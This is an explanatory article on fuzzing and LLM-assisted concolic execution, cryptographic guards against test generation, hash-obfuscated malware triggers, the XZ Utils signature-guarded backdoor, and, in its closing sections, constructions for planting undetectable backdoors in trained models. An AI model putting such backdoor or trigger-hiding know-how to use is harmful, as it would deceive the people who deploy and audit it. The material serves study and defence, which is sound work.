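To test whether the annotations were competing with one another, Vadayath and colleagues made 15 copies of the database program SQLite, each with annotations for a single bug. The fuzzer generally reached the annotated bugs more often but did not consistently trigger them faster. With human annotations, it found one bug that it had missed in the earlier runs, but failed to find another that it had found in those runs. Both bugs were rare enough that chance could explain the difference.

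The annotation for another SQLite bug provided almost no information. Of the 2,995 saved inputs that reached the faulty code, 2,978 produced the same value for the annotated variable, so the fuzzer could not rank them by how close they were to triggering the bug.

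## Can a language model read the code and supply the missing input?

Vadayath and colleagues had language models write annotations, but the fuzzer still had to find the input. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text and code, can also read the source and write the input itself. The toy parser's source contains everything needed to reach regions A and C: the constant "DEMO", the checksum algorithm, the equation and the table of commands. A model could turn these into a short script:

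```
body = 24 zero bytes          # bytes 8 to 31 of the file
body[1..2] = 1000             # x = 0 and y = 1000
state = 0
for i in 19..23:              # the five command bytes
    body[i] = the c for which TABLE[state][c] == state + 1
    state = state + 1
file = "DEMO" + CRC32(body) + body
```

The script fills in the numbers and commands first and computes the checksum last, so one file passes both opening checks and reaches both regions. A model can easily make a mistake, such as storing the two bytes of y in the wrong order, but running the parser once would reveal it. Recent systems rely on the model to propose an input and then run the program to see whether it works.

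### Replacing the constraint solver

Meng, Duck and Roychoudhury (2024), in *Large Language Model assisted Hybrid Fuzzing*, replace the constraint solver with a language model. Their hybrid fuzzer, HyLLfuzz, runs AFL until it stops finding new branches, then looks for a branch that has gone only one way and a seed that reaches it. It runs the program on that seed and reduces the executed code to a slice, which contains only the statements that affect the branch's condition. HyLLfuzz gives the model the slice and the seed and instructs it to change the seed so that the condition holds. AFL then tests the changed seed.

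One example comes from cJSON, a small library that reads the text format JSON. JSON can represent a character as "\u" followed by four hexadecimal digits, and one branch in cJSON runs only if these digits are between D800 and DBFF. The seed contained "\u8879", and the model changed it to "\uD800".

This saves time because the slice stays in C and needs no translation into formulas or hand-written models of library functions. Common library functions are usually in a language model's training data, and Meng and colleagues write that the model can often infer what an unfamiliar function does from its name, its comments and the surrounding code.

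The example is not very hard for a fuzzer, though. Changing the first "8" to "D" gives D879, which is also in the range. In a 250-byte file, random single-byte changes would make this change about once in 64,000 runs, or about every six seconds at 10,000 runs a second. A later condition compares 12 characters with a fixed string, which REDQUEEN could copy into the input.

Meng and colleagues report that HyLLfuzz covered 40% to 50% more branches than the hybrid fuzzers QSYM and Intriguer, and that its solving rounds were 4 to 19 times as fast. They also compared it with plain AFL, but not with REDQUEEN or AFL++ with CmpLog, so it is unclear how many of the extra branches required a language model.

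*Hybrid Language Processor Fuzzing via LLM-Based Constraint Solving* applies the same idea to compilers and interpreters. Its fuzzer, HLPFuzz, found 52 bugs in nine of these programs, five times as many as the next-best fuzzer. Developers have confirmed 37 of them.

### Giving the model tools

An agent is a language model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing the next one. *Agentic Concolic Execution* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes ConcoLLMic, a concolic executor that uses two agents. One picks a branch to reverse and describes the condition for reaching it. The other finds an input that satisfies that condition, and can run Python scripts or call the exact solver Z3 to do so.

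Before testing starts, a model adds logging statements to the source code to record which blocks each run executes. This works in any programming language. ConcoLLMic gives the first agent the executed files with the unexecuted blocks removed, so the agent can see the path the program took and the conditions it failed to meet.

Luo and colleagues illustrate this with a program that reads two numbers and counts the 32-bit floating-point values between them. A bug appears if there are 20 or fewer. The starting inputs, 1.00 and 1.00001, have 84 values between them, so the program's loop runs 84 times. A conventional executor would collect hundreds of conditions from these iterations, most of them about individual bits. KLEE could not handle them until researchers spent more than ten months building a version for floating-point numbers.

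ConcoLLMic's first agent instead wrote the condition as a sentence: the range must contain no more than 20 distinct values. The second agent estimated the gap between neighbouring values near 1.0, then wrote a script that stepped through 20 of those values. The script returned 1.000002384185791, which triggered the bug when used as the second number.

The agents can write conditions in ordinary language, program code or formal logic. They called the solver Z3 repeatedly for woff2, a font library whose binary format has many fields that depend on one another, but rarely for other programs.

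ConcoLLMic keeps an input if it reaches the intended lines or any other new code. About 75% of the inputs generated for C and C++ programs reached the intended lines, as measured with a standard coverage tool.

### How ConcoLLMic performed

Luo and colleagues compared ConcoLLMic with four symbolic executors and AFL++ on eight C and C++ programs, running every tool five times on each program. The other tools ran for 48 hours, while ConcoLLMic stopped after 30 minutes without new coverage, usually two to six hours into a run. ConcoLLMic used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from February 2025, so a newer model might do better.

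ConcoLLMic also found 11 previously unknown bugs, including two in programs that mix programming languages. The table shows how many of these bugs each of the other tools found.

| Tool | Additional branches ConcoLLMic covered, on average | Number of the 11 bugs the tool found |
|---|---|---|
| KLEE | 233% | 1 |
| KLEE-Pending | 135% | 1 |
| SymCC | 130% | 4 |
| SymSan | 115% | 5 |
| AFL++ | 81% | 3 |

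AFL++ covered more code than ConcoLLMic only on libyaml, a library for reading configuration files. The comparison is hard to interpret without knowing whether AFL++ used CmpLog.

Six of the 11 bugs were found by ConcoLLMic alone. But three of those six were in programs that the other tools did not support. Two were in mixed-language programs, and one was in libsoup, a web library that receives its input over a network. These three bugs are evidence that ConcoLLMic handles more kinds of programs, but not that it reasons better.

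Four of the projects with new bugs or coverage gains were already part of OSS-Fuzz. Luo and colleagues describe what it took to reach some of the bugs:

- The libsoup bug, CVE-2025-4945, needs a web message that contains a cookie with a malformed expiry date. The date has to make a calculation overflow.
- One bug in the audio encoder oggenc appears only if a particular block of a WAV file declares a wrong size.
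- A bug in the search tool krep occurs only in a mode that the user selects with a command-line option.

A fuzzer that changes only the contents of a file cannot select krep's mode, so the obstacle is the harness, as in many of Gao and colleagues' cases. For each test, ConcoLLMic writes a new harness, a Python program that sets the options, creates the files and starts the target.

In one test of the calculator program bc, the agent tried to reach code that runs only when the system has no memory left, which no input file was likely to cause. It wrote a replacement for the memory allocation function that failed from the 30th call onwards, compiled it and loaded it into bc. The program then ran the error-handling code.

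On 26 small floating-point programs, ConcoLLMic covered 78% of the branches on average, compared with 65% for the special version of KLEE and 38% for ordinary KLEE. ConcoLLMic took about eight minutes and cost $1.05 per program, while the special version of KLEE took 46 seconds.

### What each input costs

ConcoLLMic took an average of 69 seconds to produce each input, at a cost of $0.21. SymCC produced inputs for bc about 800 times as fast. In 69 seconds, a fuzzer running 10,000 inputs a second could try 690,000, which is usually enough to guess a two-byte constant but not a three-byte one. As with constraint solving, it makes sense to try the fuzzer first.

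ConcoLLMic's inputs were much more useful on average. It needed only 31 of them to match the final coverage of the best symbolic executor on each program. Reaching that coverage took ConcoLLMic 32 minutes and cost about $6. Adding the logging statements cost another $0.56 per thousand lines, but this only has to be done once if the code doesn't change. A full run on one of the real programs, including the logging, cost between $20 and $94.

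Nearly half of the money went on giving the first agent the code to read. This could become a problem for larger programs, because most of the programs tested had only tens of thousands of lines. Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* argues that having agents reason through repositories of a million lines is too expensive to sustain, and that running the program gives precise answers far more cheaply.

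Combining ConcoLLMic with a fuzzer would reduce the cost, but Luo and colleagues have not yet done so. One difficulty is that AFL++ mutates files, while a ConcoLLMic test may also depend on command-line options or a replaced system function.

Some other tools use the model to choose which path to explore next. *Cottontail* does this for highly structured inputs, and *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026) proposes it for concolic testing in general. In a preliminary test, Luo and colleagues found no significant difference between letting the model choose the next input and using a conventional rule such as depth-first search, so most of ConcoLLMic's advantage probably comes from how it describes and solves conditions.

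### Writing generators and guides for the fuzzer

A model can also save money by writing something the fuzzer reuses. *Directed Greybox Fuzzing via Large Language Model* (2025) presents HGFuzzer, which tries to reach a location in the code that the tester chooses. The model writes a harness that calls the relevant code, a first input that gets close to the location, and mutation rules suited to the suspected bug. The fuzzer then uses these to generate and run tests. HGFuzzer triggered 17 of 20 known vulnerabilities, 11 of them within a minute, and was at least 24.8 times as fast as the fuzzers it was compared with.

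In *Locus* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2026), an agent writes predicates, which are conditions on the program's state, to guide a fuzzer towards a chosen target. These predicates are similar to the annotations in the previous section and could have the same drawback if they draw the fuzzer away from other bugs.

Compilers need a different approach because their input is a program. Most random changes to a C program produce a syntax error, and the compiler rejects the file before running its optimization code. *FUNFUZZ* (Rodríguez Béjar, Romera Paredes and Hernández-Ramos, 2026) uses a language model to write complete C and C++ programs, working from documentation and examples instead of the compiler's source.

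FunFuzz compiles each program and scores it by how much new compiler code it covers. It then includes a high-scoring program in the model's next prompt, with an instruction to write a variation or something new. Models tend to repeat themselves, so FunFuzz runs several searches on different topics, such as memory allocation or error handling, and exchanges good programs between them every three hours.

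In 24-hour runs on the compiler GCC, FunFuzz covered up to 27% more code than the earlier fuzzer Fuzz4All with C programs and up to 31% more with C++. On the compiler Clang, the largest gains were 9% with C and 4% with C++. FunFuzz found 119 distinct bugs, of which developers confirmed 80. Because Fuzz4All also uses a language model, the coverage gains measure the benefit of FunFuzz's improved search, not of using a model.

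### Wrong answers and remembered code

Luo and colleagues examined 50 of ConcoLLMic's failures on oggenc. In 36% of them, the agent had chosen code that no input could reach, often because the compiler had left it out of the program. In another 30%, the program crashed on a bug before reaching the target. The agents described the condition wrongly in 24% of cases and produced an input that did not match the description in 6%. The remaining 4% ran out of time.

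ConcoLLMic runs every input, so a wrong answer from the model wastes time and money but does not produce a false bug report. However, as with Fuzzy-Sat, failing to find an input does not prove that none exists, and Luo and colleagues state that their method cannot verify programs.

Reaching a faulty line does not always expose the bug. ConcoLLMic reached a faulty line in krep but missed the bug, which KLEE-Pending found. Luo and colleagues explain that they had asked ConcoLLMic's agents to cover new code, not to look for values that would make it fail.

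Someone who plants a backdoor may also try to mislead the model. If the model infers what a function does from its name and comments, a false name or comment could lead it to misdescribe the condition that triggers the backdoor. Running the model's proposed input would show that it doesn't meet the condition, but the backdoor would remain hidden.

Good results may also come partly from memory. The model has probably seen many open-source programs during training, along with their tests and discussions of their bugs. This is a particular concern for HGFuzzer, because the 20 vulnerabilities in its evaluation were already known and the model may have read descriptions of them.

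To check for memorization, Luo and colleagues included two programs, krep and confetti, that were published after Claude 3.7 Sonnet's training data ended. Performance did not drop, and ConcoLLMic found a new bug in each. But these are two of the smallest programs in the tests, with 4,000 and 9,000 lines, and confetti was the only one on which ConcoLLMic did not significantly outperform SymCC. The 11 new bugs are better evidence against memorization, since nobody had reported them before.

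### Values that the code does not contain

Reading the source does not help a language model reach region B of the toy parser, because the source contains only a one-way hash of the 16 correct bytes. The model could write a script that tries likely phrases, but this would work only if the parser's author had chosen a guessable one.

An agent that controls the program's environment could still make region B run by replacing a library's comparison function with one that always reports a match, just as ConcoLLMic replaced the memory allocation function in bc. A tester could then look for bugs in region B, but the agent would not have found the 16 bytes, and the unmodified parser would still reject its file at that check.

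## Why do cryptographic conditions defeat both fuzzers and solvers?

None of the methods described so far can find the 16 bytes that lead to region B of the toy parser, because they would have to invert SHA-256, a one-way hash. But a condition that uses a cryptographic function is not always hard to meet, because the difficulty depends on what the tester has to supply.

### Copying, inverting and signing

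| Guard | What the tester has to supply | What this takes |
|---|---|---|
| A checksum or hash stored in the input | The result of a calculation that the program performs | Running the program and copying the result |
| A hash compared with a constant in the code | An input that gives a particular result | Inverting the hash function |
| A digital signature | A value that depends on a secret key | The key, which the program does not contain |

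Suppose the toy parser protected its data with a SHA-256 hash in the file instead of a CRC-32 checksum. The field would grow from four bytes to 32, but the fuzzer could still finish the data, run the parser on it, and copy the hash the parser computed into the field. Wang and colleagues repair checksums in the same order, finalizing the data first.

A tester who controls the program can usually get past even a message authentication code, a checksum that depends on a secret key as well as the data. The program needs the key to check the code, and it normally computes the correct value in the process, so the tester can read that value from memory. Wang and colleagues left such keyed hashes to future work.

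Region B reverses the problem, because the hash is fixed and the tester has to find an input that produces it. Running the parser on a wrong input gives only that input's hash, which does not help to find the right one.

A signature check contains no usable answer either. In RSA signatures, the program raises the signature to a known power, divides by a large known number and keeps the remainder. It then compares this remainder with a number derived from the hash of the message. A fuzzer can log both numbers, but to make them match it would have to find a signature that gives the required remainder, and nobody knows a practical way to do that without the secret key. It could instead pick an arbitrary signature and look for a message that matches it, but then it would have to invert the hash.

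Signatures also protect a guard better than a stored hash does. Anyone who sees the 16 bytes for region B can reuse them. A signature is valid for only one message, so a tester who captures a signed message still cannot sign another.

### Why a solver can force a CRC

If region B used CRC-32 instead of SHA-256 and compared the result with a constant, the tester would still have to work backwards from that constant to an input, but a solver could do it.

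CRC-32 is affine over bits. Each bit of the checksum is the XOR of certain input bits, sometimes flipped at the end. Flipping one input bit therefore always flips the same checksum bits, whatever the rest of the data contains. For any three inputs a, b and c of equal length,

CRC(a XOR b XOR c) = CRC(a) XOR CRC(b) XOR CRC(c).

A four-bit CRC shows how to use this. Suppose the checksum is 0101 and the program requires 1111. The two differ by 0101 XOR 1111 = 1010. With one common choice of four-bit CRC, flipping each of the last four bits of the data has this effect:

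| Bit flipped | Change in the checksum |
|---|---|
| Last | 0011 |
| Second to last | 0110 |
| Third to last | 1100 |
| Fourth to last | 1011 |

Since 0110 XOR 1100 = 1010, flipping the second-to-last and third-to-last bits gives the required checksum. No other combination of these four bits does.

For CRC-32, the solver has 32 equations, one for each checksum bit, with the free input bits as unknowns. If 32 neighbouring bits are free, there is always exactly one solution, and Gaussian elimination finds it almost instantly. A tester could therefore set 12 of the 16 bytes to any values and calculate the other four, as long as those four are adjacent.

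In practice, the executor may not give the solver these equations. QSYM, for example, fixes the input bytes when a program calculates a CRC with a lookup table. But a 32-bit checksum is short enough to guess outside the program. Code that only calculates CRCs could try all 4.3 billion values of four bytes in minutes.

### Why SHA-256 gives a search nothing to follow

SHA-256 processes each block in 64 rounds. Each round rotates 32-bit words, combines them with XOR, uses the bits of one word to choose between the bits of two others, and adds words together with carries. Rotations and XORs alone would give equations as easy to solve as those for CRC-32. The choices and carries make the equations nonlinear, and repeating them mixes every input bit into every output bit. A symbolic executor can still build the formula, but nobody knows a practical way to solve it.

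A search that measures distance to the required hash does no better. Flipping one input bit flips about half of the hash's 256 bits, in a pattern that looks random. The hash of a wrong input therefore differs from the required hash in about 128 bits, usually give or take about 8, whether the input has 15 of its 16 bytes right or none.

Splitting the comparison into bytes gives a fuzzer feedback, but that feedback doesn't help it match a hash. The fuzzer would match the first byte after about 256 tries and keep that input. But the next mutation would change the whole hash, so each further byte would multiply the number of tries by 256, whereas the tries needed for each letter of "DEMO" only add up. Matching five of the hash's 32 bytes would take about three and a half years at 10,000 runs a second.

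Guessing the input directly means searching 2^128 (about 3.4 × 10^38) possibilities. A billion computers, each trying a billion inputs a second, would need about five trillion years on average to find it.

Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is one-way. Confidence in it comes from more than 20 years of failed attempts to invert it.

### How far solvers have got with weakened hashes

Cryptographers measure progress by attacking versions of a hash function with fewer rounds or steps. Much of the work with solvers has been on MD4, a 48-step function from 1990. De, Kumarasubramanian and Venkatesan inverted a 39-step version in 2007. Fifteen years later, in 2022, Oleg Zaikin reached 43 steps by splitting the problem into many smaller ones. By 2012, researchers had also used a solver to invert a 28-step version of MD5, MD4's 64-step successor.

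The MD4 results depended on there being many possible answers. An MD4 input block has 512 bits and the hash has only 128, so a huge number of inputs give the same hash. The researchers could add conditions that made the search easier and still expect a solution to remain. In region B, the input has 128 bits and the hash has 256, so there is probably only one solution, and almost any extra condition of this kind would rule it out.

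In 2012, Khovratovich, Rechberger and Savelieva described an attack on 45 of SHA-256's 64 rounds. It would take about 2^255.5 operations, barely fewer than the 2^256 needed to find a matching input by guessing, so nobody could carry it out.

Researchers have got further with collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with the same hash. In 2024, a team partly relied on solvers to produce a collision for 31 steps of SHA-256. But even a collision for the full function would not be enough to reach region B, because the hash there is fixed in advance, whereas an attacker looking for a collision can choose both inputs.

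### Reusing hashes that the program has already computed

A tester can sometimes get past a hash without inverting it. Godefroid, in *Higher-Order Test Generation* (2011), treats the hash as an unknown function and records its inputs and outputs whenever the program calls it. He uses an example much like this:

```
if x == hash(y):
    if y == 10: error()
```

Suppose the first run has x = 33 and y = 42, and hash(42) is 567. An ordinary concolic executor replaces the call to hash with 567, so it records x ≠ 567. It negates this condition and sets x to 567, so the next run passes the first check.

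The second check is harder. The executor negates y ≠ 10 and proposes x = 567 and y = 10. But changing y also changes the hash, so the program now fails the first check.

Godefroid's method keeps the connection between x and y by writing the first condition as x = h(y), where h stands for the unknown function. It also records that h(42) = 567. Finding values that satisfy the condition is not enough, because the solver could choose a function h that makes it true. For example, it could set h(0) = 0 and return x = 0 and y = 0, which would fail if the real hash of 0 were different.

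The solver therefore has to find a rule for choosing inputs that works for every function consistent with the recorded values. Here the rule is to set y to 10 and x to h(10). Since h(10) is still unknown, the tester first runs the program with y = 10 and observes the hash, say 66. A final run with x = 66 and y = 10 reaches the error.

The method can also appear to invert a hash if the program has already computed the right value. Godefroid gives the example of a lexer, the part of a compiler or interpreter that divides its input into words. Many lexers recognize keywords by their hashes, which are computed when the program starts and stored in a table. If the executor observes that hash("while") = 52, and a later branch requires a word with the hash 52, it can supply "while".

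Godefroid tried a simplified version of this with Microsoft's concolic executor SAGE and the solver Z3. In experiments he describes as preliminary, it got through the lexer of a simple parser, where ordinary concolic execution did no better than random testing. If a lexer's hashes are hard-coded, the program does not compute them at the start, but the executor can collect them from valid files that contain the keywords.

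The method cannot reach region B unless one of the seeds already contains the right 16 bytes. It also fails on the condition

x == hash(y) and y == hash(x),

because setting either value changes what the other has to be. A condition such as hash(x) == hash(y) + 1 is solvable only if the executor happens to have seen two hashes that differ by one.

Recording every unknown function would also be too slow for large programs. Godefroid notes that a single symbolic run of Excel on a 45-kilobyte file executes nearly a billion instructions. He therefore suggests that the tester name the few functions worth recording.

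### Hard conditions that are not cryptographic

A solver can also fail on much simpler conditions. Xu, Zhao and colleagues wrote more than 60 small programs to find out which conditions stop symbolic executors (*On Benchmarking the Capability of Symbolic Execution Tools with Logic Bombs*, 2017). Each contains a logic bomb, a piece of code that runs only if the input meets one difficult condition. The programs cover 12 kinds of difficulty, including loops, parallel threads, floating-point numbers, calls to outside libraries and cryptographic functions.

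The executor angr triggered 21 of the bombs, KLEE nine and Triton three. Some failures came from missing features. For example, Triton did not support a standard C function that converts text to a number, and angr could follow a lookup in one array but not when the result was used as the position in a second array.

A fuzzer would soon satisfy many of these conditions by blind guessing. The single character "7" triggers one of the floating-point bombs, which depends on a computer being unable to store 0.1 exactly. Another program requires a positive number i for which 254748364 × i is negative. With 32-bit integers, i = 9 works because the product is too large to store and wraps round to a negative number.

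One of the programs, a cryptographic bomb, compares the SHA-1 hash of its input with a constant, as region B does with SHA-256. Xu and colleagues write that symbolic executors generally cannot handle such programs. SHA-1 runs 80 rounds, each with several operations on individual bits. Guessing the input does not help either.

An ordinary condition on a product can become a cryptographic one. *Symbolon* (2026), which describes a tool that rewrites code to make it easier for KLEE to analyse, notes that KLEE's solver either models products of unknown values imprecisely or runs out of time on them. But a short program can try possible factors to find two numbers greater than 1 whose product is a given 32-bit constant. If the constant is instead the product of two secret primes with more than 300 digits each, finding those primes would break an RSA key.

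Recent tools have triggered most of the logic bombs. Bouras and Mechtaev (2026), in *Defusing Logic Bombs in Symbolic Execution with LLM-Generated Ghost Code*, tested their tool Gordian on 53 of them. Three versions of KLEE triggered between 17 and 21, the language-model agents of ConcoLLMic triggered between 33 and 35, and Gordian triggered up to 50.

Gordian keeps the solver but uses a language model to write helper code for the parts that the solver cannot handle. One kind of helper runs a calculation backwards. Bouras and Mechtaev illustrate this with a mathematical function that contains roughly these lines:

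```
if abs(x) >= 2:
    s = sin(x)
    c = cos(x)
    if s*c < 0: ...
```

Gordian first treats s and c as unknowns unrelated to x. The solver returns s = 10 and c = −1, whose product is negative. No angle has a sine of 10, but the model has written a search for the x whose sine and cosine come closest to these values, and it returns about 1.67. That value fails the first condition, so Gordian moves x to the nearest value that satisfies it, 2. The sine of 2 is about 0.909 and the cosine is about −0.416, so the product is negative and both conditions hold. Gordian then runs the original program to confirm this.

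The approximate answer was good enough because a small change to x has only a small effect on its sine and cosine, so Gordian could move x from 1.67 to 2 and still get a negative product. With SHA-256, an input close to the right one is no better than any other, and nobody knows how to write the backwards calculation from hash to input.

Even for ordinary functions, the helper code often fails. Bouras and Mechtaev examined 100 attempts to run a calculation backwards in the logic bombs, 45 of which led to an input that reached the intended path. In 22 cases, the model wrote a function that was neither an inverse nor a useful approximation. Gordian can also use other kinds of helper, such as a simplified version of the difficult code.

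The logic bombs have been public for years, so the models may have seen some of them during training. The same is true of FDLibM, a widely used mathematics library on which Gordian also did well. Gordian covered up to 90% of the lines, compared with 70% for the best version of KLEE and 31% for ConcoLLMic. ConcoLLMic had done better than KLEE on the small floating-point programs in its developers' own tests. Bouras and Mechtaev suggest that a language model cannot reliably predict which input will satisfy a long chain of floating-point conditions.

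### Hiding code behind a hash

A program's author can use a one-way function to stop others from finding out what the program does. Sharif, Lanzi and colleagues (2008) studied this possibility in *Impeding Malware Analysis Using Conditional Code Obfuscation* so that defenders could prepare for it. Malware often waits for a trigger, such as a command from the attacker. One of their examples starts recording keystrokes when it receives the command "startkeylogger". An analyst can read this command in the program, and a fuzzer can copy it from the comparison.

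Sharif and colleagues replace the command with its hash. The program hashes each input and compares the result with the stored hash, so it still responds to the right command but no longer contains it. This turns a magic value into a guard like region B's.

A tester could still change the program to skip the comparison, or read the code behind it. Sharif and colleagues prevent this by encrypting that code with a key derived from the command. If the tester forces the program past the check, the program decrypts the code with the wrong key and will probably crash. The methods for testing code behind a checksum fail here because they assume that the code will run once the check is removed.

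Sharif and colleagues built a tool that makes these changes automatically and tried it on seven malicious Linux programs. The tool concealed the code behind 87 of the 92 triggers they had identified by hand. But 52 of the 92 triggers came from a single program, which suits the method especially well because it receives its commands as text.

The hash protects a trigger better when there are more plausible inputs. Of the 87 concealed triggers, 59 were strings and 28 were whole numbers. A 32-bit number has only 4.3 billion possible values, so an analyst who can test a million hashes a second would need at most 72 minutes. A string of ten random lower-case letters has about 1.4 × 10^14 possibilities, which would take up to 39 hours at a billion hashes a second. Common words would take far less time. If the program compares the current date with a hidden one, the analyst only has to try valid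 dates.

The method also requires a condition that tests for one exact value. Sharif and colleagues give the example of an attack that starts if the day of the month is between the 11th and the 19th. Hashing does not preserve the order of numbers, so the program could no longer tell whether a day was in the range, and no single value would serve as the key.

Sharif and colleagues recommend that defenders record a suspicious program's network traffic as well as the program itself, because the traffic may contain a real command that satisfies the condition. They add that the unusual combination of hashing and decryption could make such malware easier to detect, even if an analyst cannot determine what it does.

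### The XZ Utils backdoor

Versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1 of XZ Utils, released in February and March 2024, contained a backdoor guarded by a signature. XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools that most Linux systems include. A contributor who used the name Jia Tan had worked on the project for more than two years and become one of its maintainers.

The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, which lets administrators log in to a server remotely. OpenSSH does not use XZ Utils directly, but on some Linux systems it loads another library that does. The backdoor intercepted one step of the login process and looked for a hidden command in the data the client sent. It ran the command only if the command carried a valid signature from the backdoor's maker. Otherwise, the login continued as usual.

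The backdoor contained the public key that checks these signatures, but only its maker had the secret key. A fuzzer sending login attempts to an infected server would never have got a command to run, and reading the code would not have helped it produce a valid command. After the discovery, researchers replaced the public key in a copy of the backdoor with their own. They could then sign commands and study how the backdoor worked, but unmodified infected servers would still reject their signatures. A trained model can have a hidden behaviour protected in the same way.

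Ordinary fuzzing of XZ Utils would probably have missed the backdoor for a simpler reason too. The build script that activated it was in the packages that Jia Tan released but not in the project's public repository, so a fuzzing service that compiled the code from the repository would have tested a program without the backdoor. In 2023, Jia Tan also changed the project's OSS-Fuzz settings to turn off a feature that the backdoor later used.

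Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 without triggering it. While measuring the database's performance, he noticed that remote logins to his test system were using an unusual amount of processor time. A failed login took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and published his findings on 29 March, before the infected versions had reached most stable Linux releases. The signature check kept anyone but the attacker from using the backdoor, but the code that set it up ran at every login and slowed the system down.

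## Can a trained model hide behaviour behind a condition nobody can find?

Once researchers knew where the XZ Utils backdoor was, they could read its code. A trained model is harder to read because it consists mostly of weights, numbers that training adjusts until the model gives good answers, and there may be no recognizable "if" among them. Whoever trains the model could therefore hide a guard in the weights.

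*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on its own records. But the company may have built the model so that a tiny change to an application, such as different final digits in the requested amount, always gets the loan approved. The company could then charge applicants to make that change for them.

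The change that sets off this backdoor is called its trigger, and it can differ between applications. The company keeps a secret backdoor key and uses it to work out a small change for each application.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One trains a model and produces a backdoor key. The other uses the key to change any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer.

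The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of n, a number that sets the level of security. An efficient test may do slightly better than guessing, but its advantage must shrink faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n as n grows.

Black-box undetectability applies to a tester who can only give the model inputs and see its answers, while white-box undetectability applies to one who also has the complete model, including every weight. A bank that uses the model over the internet can run only black-box tests, but a bank with its own copy can run both kinds.

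Under either definition, a backdoored model must be about as accurate as one without a backdoor, because otherwise measuring its accuracy would reveal the backdoor. The definitions cover only tests of the model itself, so they do not guarantee that a trigger will go unnoticed when somebody uses it.

### A checksum made of plus and minus signs

The simplest construction starts with a trained network whose inputs are positive and negative numbers. The attacker divides the inputs into n groups and secretly decides, at random, whether each group must contain an odd or an even number of non-negative values. The attacker then adds a component that checks these conditions. If all n hold, the modified network outputs the sign of one input the attacker chose in advance. Otherwise, it outputs the original network's answer.

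An input has a one-in-two chance of meeting each of the n conditions, so it triggers the backdoor by accident with probability 2^-n. That is one in eight for three conditions and about one in a trillion for 40.

In this example, a model judges an application from 12 inputs in three groups. When the backdoor fires, the last value in group 2 determines the answer. The model refuses the application, but the attacker wants a positive answer, which means approval.

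| Group | Original values | Non-negative values | Secret condition | Changes | Non-negative values afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8, −0.3, 0.5, −0.9 | 2 | Odd | −0.3 becomes 0.3 | 3 |
| 2 | −0.2, 0.6, −0.7, −0.4 | 1 | Odd | −0.4 becomes 0.4, −0.2 becomes 0.2 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.3, −0.5 | 3 | Even | 0.1 becomes −0.1 | 2 |

The attacker changes −0.4 to 0.4 to select approval. Group 2 then has an even number of non-negative values, so the attacker has to change a second value in that group. Groups 1 and 3 need one change each, which makes four in total. In general, the attacker has to change at most n + 1 values.

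Changing four out of 12 values is a lot, but the number of changes depends on the number of groups, not the size of the input. An image with three million values divided into 100 groups would require at most 101 changes. The attacker can also pick values close to zero, so that reversing their signs makes little difference.

A black-box tester gets the same all-or-nothing feedback as a fuzzer guessing "DEMO", because an input that meets all but one of the conditions gets an ordinary answer. But anyone who reads the network can find the groups and their conditions, then use the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues add that an observer who collected enough triggered inputs could also learn how to make new ones. The conditions are XOR equations, like those of a CRC, so the observer could work them out by Gaussian elimination.

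### Replacing the checksum with a signature

To prevent this, Goldwasser and colleagues replace the checksum with a digital signature. They treat each input as three parts: the main content, one bit for the answer the attacker wants, and a space for a signature. If the signature is valid for the other two parts, the model gives the answer the bit selects. Otherwise, it answers as the original model would. The model contains the public key, and the attacker keeps the secret key. With n-bit signatures, the attacker again changes at most n + 1 bits of the input.

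The proof of black-box undetectability relies on the two models differing only on inputs with a valid signature. A tester who found a difference without the secret key would have forged a signature, so an efficient test for the backdoor would also be an efficient way to forge signatures.

This argument holds even if the tester can read every weight, because the public key does not help anyone sign. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, since cryptographers can build signatures from any one-way function. The attacker can add this backdoor to any finished model without its training data.

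Seeing triggered inputs does not help an observer make new ones either, a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability. Suppose an observer studies many triggered inputs and then produces a new input that fools the model. If the new input contains a new valid signature, the observer has forged that signature. If it doesn't, the observer could have found the input without seeing any triggered ones, by putting a different public key into a copy of the model and signing practice examples with the matching secret key.

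The definition has to allow for the second case because models without a backdoor also have adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly so that the model misclassifies them. Non-replicability guarantees only that seeing triggered inputs does not make such examples easier to find.

Someone who reads the network could notice the component that checks signatures and remove it, though they still could not use the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a version that needs only four layers and looks more like part of an ordinary network, but they cannot prove that it would escape notice.

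### Hiding the backdoor in random numbers

The white-box constructions add no component to the network. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the procedure uses.

The main construction applies to a procedure called random Fourier features, which trains a network with one hidden layer. Each unit i in that layer has a list of weights g_i and an offset b_i. For an input x, it outputs

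cos(2π(g_i · x + b_i)),

where g_i · x means multiplying each input value by its weight and adding up the results. The procedure draws the weights at random from a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and never changes them. Training sets only the final layer, which takes a weighted sum of the cosines and answers according to its sign.

The attacker chooses a secret key, a list of numbers as long as the input, and draws the weights from a different distribution. This distribution makes g_i · key fall almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers for every unit, for example at 3.5 or −1.5. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds the key to the input.

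Suppose g_i · x + b_i is 0.1, so the unit outputs cos(2π × 0.1), or about 0.81. If g_i · key is 3.5, adding the key raises 0.1 to 3.6. The whole-number part doesn't affect the cosine, so the output is cos(2π × 0.6), or about −0.81. The same happens in every unit, so the weighted sum changes sign and the answer flips. The proof requires that the original sum not be extremely close to zero, because adding the key only approximately negates each unit's output.

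The weights look normally distributed in every direction except along the key, where they form thin, evenly spaced layers. Cryptographers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Distinguishing it from a normal distribution is as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), such as estimating the distance between the closest two points. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers depends on these problems being hard.

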